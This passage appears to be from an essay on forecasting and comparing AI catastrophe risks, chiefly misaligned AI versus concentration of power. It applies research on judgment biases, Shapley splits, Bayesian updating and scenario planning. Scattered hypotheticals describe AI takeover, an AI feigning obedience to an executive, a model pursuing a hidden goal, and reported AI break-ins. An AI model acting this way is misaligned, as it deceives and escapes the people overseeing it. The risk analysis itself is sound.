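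Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. For example, a break in diplomatic relations is quite likely after an invasion, so people raise their estimate that both will happen, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. Readers of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake if they judge the whole scenario likely because each event follows naturally from the one before.

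Judging by stories also favors outcomes that result from a series of likely steps over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Barak's hot mess could happen in many unlikely ways, so a forecaster who asks only which danger has the most convincing story will probably give it too little weight.

Listing many stories for each danger creates a different problem. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in the hospital, dying later but within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The physicians overestimated the outcome they were asked about because the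 alternatives were left vague.

In another experiment, 59 hospital doctors considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the shorter list. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 study), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found similar effects with diagrams of what can go wrong in a system. People judged a cause more important when the diagram split it in two, and even experienced mechanics paid little attention to causes missing from the diagram.

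In the 2020 survey, the typical respondent gave misaligned AI about half of the danger. The survey offered three scenarios centered on misaligned AI, but only one for war and one for misuse. The answer might have been quite different if the survey had listed misaligned AI once and divided misuse into terrorism, a coup by a chief executive and a coup by a president.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend dividing broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Counting cases also helps, because splitting a category distorts estimates of frequency less than estimates of probability, according to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). A forecaster can imagine 100 futures and sort them into classes, keeping the total at 100 whenever a class is divided. For example, 70 might go acceptably and 30 badly. Misaligned AI might be necessary for 18 of the bad ones, while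 only one looks much like the *Race* ending of *AI 2027*.

### Step 2: deal with shared causes

The forecaster next asks what each of the 30 bad futures requires. Suppose 10 require only misaligned AI, 12 require only concentration of power, and 8 require both. A future that requires both might begin with an executive who puts his AI in charge of the government because he believes it is loyal to him. The AI then takes power for itself.

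| What people remove | Bad futures they prevent | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10 + 8 = 18 | 60% |
| Concentration of power | 12 + 8 = 20 | 67% |
| Both | 10 + 12 + 8 = 30 | 100% |

The two drivers' shares add up to 127% because removing either driver prevents the eight shared futures, so those futures count toward both shares. Counterfactual shares can overlap in this way and need not sum to 100%.

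Probability shares have to add up to 100%, so the forecaster must divide the eight shared futures between the two drivers. An equal split gives misaligned AI 14 futures (47%) and concentration of power 16 (53%).

Averaging over the order in which the two problems are solved gives a reason to split equally the 8 bad futures that solving either one would prevent. Solving misalignment first would prevent 18 bad futures, and dealing with concentration of power would then prevent the other 12. In the opposite order, dealing with concentration of power would prevent 20 and solving misalignment 10. On average, misalignment accounts for 14 and concentration of power for 16, the same totals as an equal split. Economists use this method, known as the Shapley value, to divide the profits of a joint project.

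But an equal split is still a convention. Someone who thinks misaligned AI did most of the damage in the shared cases could assign it six of the eight, which would give it 16 futures and concentration of power 14. That would reverse the ranking even though the two forecasters expect the same events, so a small difference between probability shares means very little.

The counterfactual shares avoid that choice but depend on what would happen without each driver. If either driver alone would have been enough to cause the eight shared disasters, removing misaligned AI would prevent only 10 bad futures, and removing concentration of power only 12. The two shares would add up to 73%, because removing just one driver would not prevent the shared disasters.

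Solving alignment can also replace one disaster with another. In some of the 10 futures that need only misaligned AI, a would-be dictator may be able to take power if AI is obedient. If five of those futures would become dictatorships, solving alignment would prevent 13 bad futures instead of 18, or 43% instead of 60%.

### Step 3: convert conditional estimates

Some published estimates apply only under a condition that is easy to overlook. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2–20%, but only for futures in which AI itself does not take over. To compare this with the chance of an AI takeover, a forecaster has to convert it:

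P(dictatorship) = P(no AI takeover) × P(dictatorship if there is no AI takeover)

The same published estimate can support opposite rankings of AI takeover and dictatorship, depending on how likely the forecaster thinks takeover is. If the forecaster gives takeover a 50% chance, the overall chance of dictatorship is 1–10%, so takeover is at least five times as likely. If the forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance, the overall chance of dictatorship is 1.8–18%, and at the top of that range dictatorship is almost twice as likely as takeover.

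This calculation assumes that the 2–20% stays the same whatever the forecaster believes about AI takeover. But someone who puts the chance of takeover at only 10% because alignment looks easy has reason to choose a figure near the top of the range, since easy alignment also helps a plotting executive.

The forecaster also has to decide beforehand whether a scenario where an AI only pretends to obey the executive counts as an AI takeover or a dictatorship, to avoid counting it twice or not at all.

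### Step 4: average over views of the world

Many forecasters are unsure which general picture of AI is right. Suppose one of them is torn between a skeptical view, which implies a 1% chance of AI takeover, and a worried view, which implies 50%. With equal credence, or degree of belief, in each, the overall chance is:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%

The worried view accounts for 25 of those 25.5 percentage points. Changing the skeptical view's figure from 1% to 0.1% would lower the result only to about 25%, while reducing the credence in the worried view from 50% to 10% would lower it to 5.9%. The forecaster should therefore spend little time refining the skeptical figure and much more assessing how believable the worried view is.

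A forecaster combining the skeptical and worried views needs to average their probabilities rather than their shares. Suppose the skeptical view implies a 5% chance of a bad outcome from any cause, and the worried view implies 60%. If misaligned AI accounts for 1 of the 5 percentage points in the skeptical view and 50 of the 60 in the worried view, its shares are 20% and 83%, which average 52%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a 32.5% chance of a bad outcome, of which misaligned AI accounts for 25.5 points, or 78%. This share is higher because the worried view contributes most of the overall chance of a bad outcome.

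This averaging is sound when only one of the views can be right, their figures describe the same event over the same period, and the credences reflect how likely each view is to be right. It goes wrong if the forecaster gives every view equal credence for lack of a better idea, because the result then depends on how the views are divided, just as the doctors' diagnoses depended on how the categories were split. If the skeptical view were split into "AI improves slowly" and "AI improves quickly but is easy to control", and all three views got a third each, the chance of takeover would fall to about 17% without any new evidence.

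Weighing two views that could each be correct is also different from combining two people's estimates. If two people look at the same evidence and answer 1% and 50%, one of them may have judged it badly. Tversky and Kahneman summarized their subjects' estimates with a geometric mean, which keeps one very high answer from dominating. The geometric mean of 1% and 50% is about 7%. That is a fair description of what a group typically thinks, but it would be the wrong method for someone who believes the worried view has an even chance of being correct.

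Even a sound average can be a poor guide to action. An international halt to AI development might be a serious mistake if the risk is 1% and clearly necessary if it is 50%. A compromise designed for a risk of 25.5% could be stricter than needed if the skeptics are right and too weak if they are wrong. When the choice of policy depends on which estimate is right, the forecaster should report both estimates along with the average.

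### Step 5: update on evidence

News about AI changes the balance between two drivers only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if misaligned AI is the driver) / P(evidence if concentration of power is the driver)

The equal split in step 2 gives odds of 14 to 16 for misaligned AI against a power grab. Suppose researchers then find that a leading model has been pursuing the same hidden goal in many unrelated jobs. The forecaster thinks this discovery would have a 30% chance of occurring in futures that misaligned AI later ruins, and a 10% chance in futures that a power grab later ruins. The evidence is three times as likely under misaligned AI, so the odds become 42 to 16, and misaligned AI's share rises from 47% to 72%.

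Now suppose the news is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and that this is 60% likely under either driver. Multiplying both sides of the odds by 0.6 gives 8.4 to 9.6, which is the same ratio as 14 to 16. The share of misaligned AI therefore stays at 47%, however dramatic the news is.

The total danger may still change. If such a speed-up is 60% likely in futures that go badly but only 40% likely in futures that go well, the odds of a bad future rise from 30:70 to 45:70. The chance of a bad outcome rises from 30% to 39%, but each danger's share of that chance stays the same. People who hear alarming news often raise their estimate of only the danger they already feared most, when they should raise their estimates of all the dangers.

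The forecaster also has to be clear about which explanations to compare. The break-ins at Hugging Face and other organizations are good evidence that training can produce reckless AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model has a secret long-term plan, because it might break into a company with or without one.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice by mistake. If two news stories reported the discovery of the hidden goal and the forecaster updated on each, the odds would rise to 126 to 16, a share of 89%.

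Experts more often err by changing their minds too little. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared how far political experts moved their estimates after events surprised them with how far their own earlier estimates required them to move. He called those who drew on many ideas foxes and those who relied on one big idea hedgehogs. Collins reports that in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%, and that in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. In the hidden-goal example, a typical fox would stop at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 52%, instead of the required 72%.

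After an event happened, many of Tetlock's experts also remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. To guard against this, forecasters can write down how likely a piece of evidence would be under each driver before they know whether it will appear.

### Step 6: separate probability from priority

A more likely danger does not always deserve more effort. Suppose an extra $100 million for alignment research would prevent one of the 30 bad futures, while the same money spent on safeguards against power grabs would prevent two, because fewer people have worked on those safeguards and cheap measures are still available.

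If an AI takeover and a dictatorship are equally bad, the safeguards do twice as much good as alignment research. If a dictatorship is half as bad, the two do equal good. If it is a tenth as bad, perhaps because people might one day overthrow the dictator, alignment research does five times as much good as the safeguards. The probabilities are the same in all three cases.

When assigning shares, the forecaster had to decide how to divide the eight futures that need both drivers. A funder can ignore that question and work on whichever driver is cheaper to remove, since removing either is enough to prevent these futures.

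The estimates of what money can achieve are usually the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has measured how many disasters $100 million of alignment research prevents, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If so, a forecaster gains little by arguing over whether misaligned AI's share is 47% or 53%.

The way a list is divided can also distort decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students wanted a brain scan. When it named four other illnesses as well, 32% did, although the symptoms were the same. A funder who reads a document with five headings for kinds of misalignment and one for coups may likewise give misalignment more weight than if it had a single heading.

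### The case for refusing probabilities

Scenario planners would trust such numbers less. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions about AI. It recommends complementing forecasts by testing strategies against several plausible futures. A number can also make a guess look more precise than it is, and officials may then prepare for the most probable future and neglect the others.

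For some sets of scenarios, probabilities that add up to 100% would not make sense because the scenarios overlap. The Government Office for Science, for example, states that its five futures are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each.

One reply is that people can forecast one-off events better than this tradition suggests. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored four large forecasting tournaments. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes how the Good Judgment Project, one of the teams, studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The organizers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the result, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If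 an event happens, a 70% forecast gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a 40% forecast gets 0.36. Although each event was unique, the scores over hundreds of events showed who was forecasting well.

This is a good answer to the claim that unique events cannot have useful probabilities, but it is much weaker for an AI takeover. The tournaments worked because the organizers soon learned what had happened and could score hundreds of questions, which no one can do for AI catastrophes.

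People who refuse to give probabilities still have to choose between policies. A government that spends ten times as much on alignment research as on preventing coups has made a judgment about the two dangers, and stating that judgment in numbers lets others criticize it. Scenario planners can answer that some policies work in every future they consider, and those policies don't require probabilities. But that answer doesn't cover measures that help in one future and do harm in another, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies.

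When a measure lowers one risk but raises another, a forecaster can work out which probability would change the decision. A treaty might, for example, prevent a fifth of AI takeovers but cause two extra dictatorships in every 100 futures. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the treaty is worthwhile when AI would otherwise take over in more than 10 of those 100 futures. Officials then only have to judge whether the risk of takeover is above or below 10%. They may agree on that even if one puts the risk at 20% and another at 60%.

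### Scenario scrutiny

Scenarios can also test a plan. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. The group says many proposals fail at this stage.

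Some alternatives turn out to have little content. People who call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI, for example, may not be able to describe who would do what. Other alternatives depend on a bad analogy. Retraining programs helped workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines, but anyone who expects them to help when AI can do all office work has to explain which jobs the workers would retrain for, and how long it would be before AI could do those too. Anyone who proposes to beat China in the AI race has to explain what the United States would do in the year after it wins.

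A proposal may also miss the main problem. Suppose a law makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose between running a system it suspects is misaligned and losing its lead to China, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The law could still work well against misuse if courts survive to enforce it. The exercise shows which danger a proposal is meant to address, even if its supporters haven't specified one.

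The group used the method on its own plans. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, its members noticed that the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash program to develop it, then changed their actual policy priorities to match.

A plan that passes this test may still be a bad one, since it could fail in many other futures. The AI Futures Project also admits that writers can become more confident in a story while remaining confused about the parts they skipped, and that working out a future in detail makes it easier to imagine and so makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found this second effect, and scenario writers are probably the most exposed to it. They would do well to write down their probabilities before they start the story.

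One commenter was skeptical of the question about incentives because some leaders act on pride or impulse, and suggested that a public insult from China's leader could change American AI policy even if American interests stayed the same. This is a fair criticism of stories in which governments always act on calculated interests, and a reason to write more than one version.

### Whose forecasts have earned trust, and on what

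When forecasters disagree, their past accuracy is a reason to trust some more than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts about AI with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

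The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

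Forecasters underestimated revenue as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by this point.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of its predicted pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of that pace. They later raised this to about 75%, using data up to July.

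An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. Its participants forecast threats to human survival along with nearer events, and 38 of those questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This weakens the case for the very low probabilities that superforecasters have given to AI catastrophes, to the extent that they were based on expecting slow progress. Someone who expected fast progress but thought the resulting systems would be easy to control has less reason to change their mind.

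Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Comparing drivers requires this kind of question, because the forecaster has to say how the danger would change if one of them disappeared.

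These track records concern how fast AI improves and how soon it affects the economy. Nobody has a record of predicting which driver causes an AI catastrophe. *AI 2027* has earned trust about speed, but it would be a mistake to extend that trust automatically to its claim that AI will hide its goals.

The methods of steps 4 and 5 can keep the two separate. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% credence in slow progress, 25% in fast progress with AI that is hard to control, and 25% in fast progress with AI that is easy to control. If the chance of AI takeover is 50% when AI is hard to control and 1% otherwise, the overall chance is about 13%. If the events of the past 18 months were three times as likely under fast progress as under slow, the credences become 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, and the chance of takeover rises to about 19%. Given fast progress, the forecaster still considers AI equally likely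 to be easy or hard to control, because the events were equally likely in both cases.
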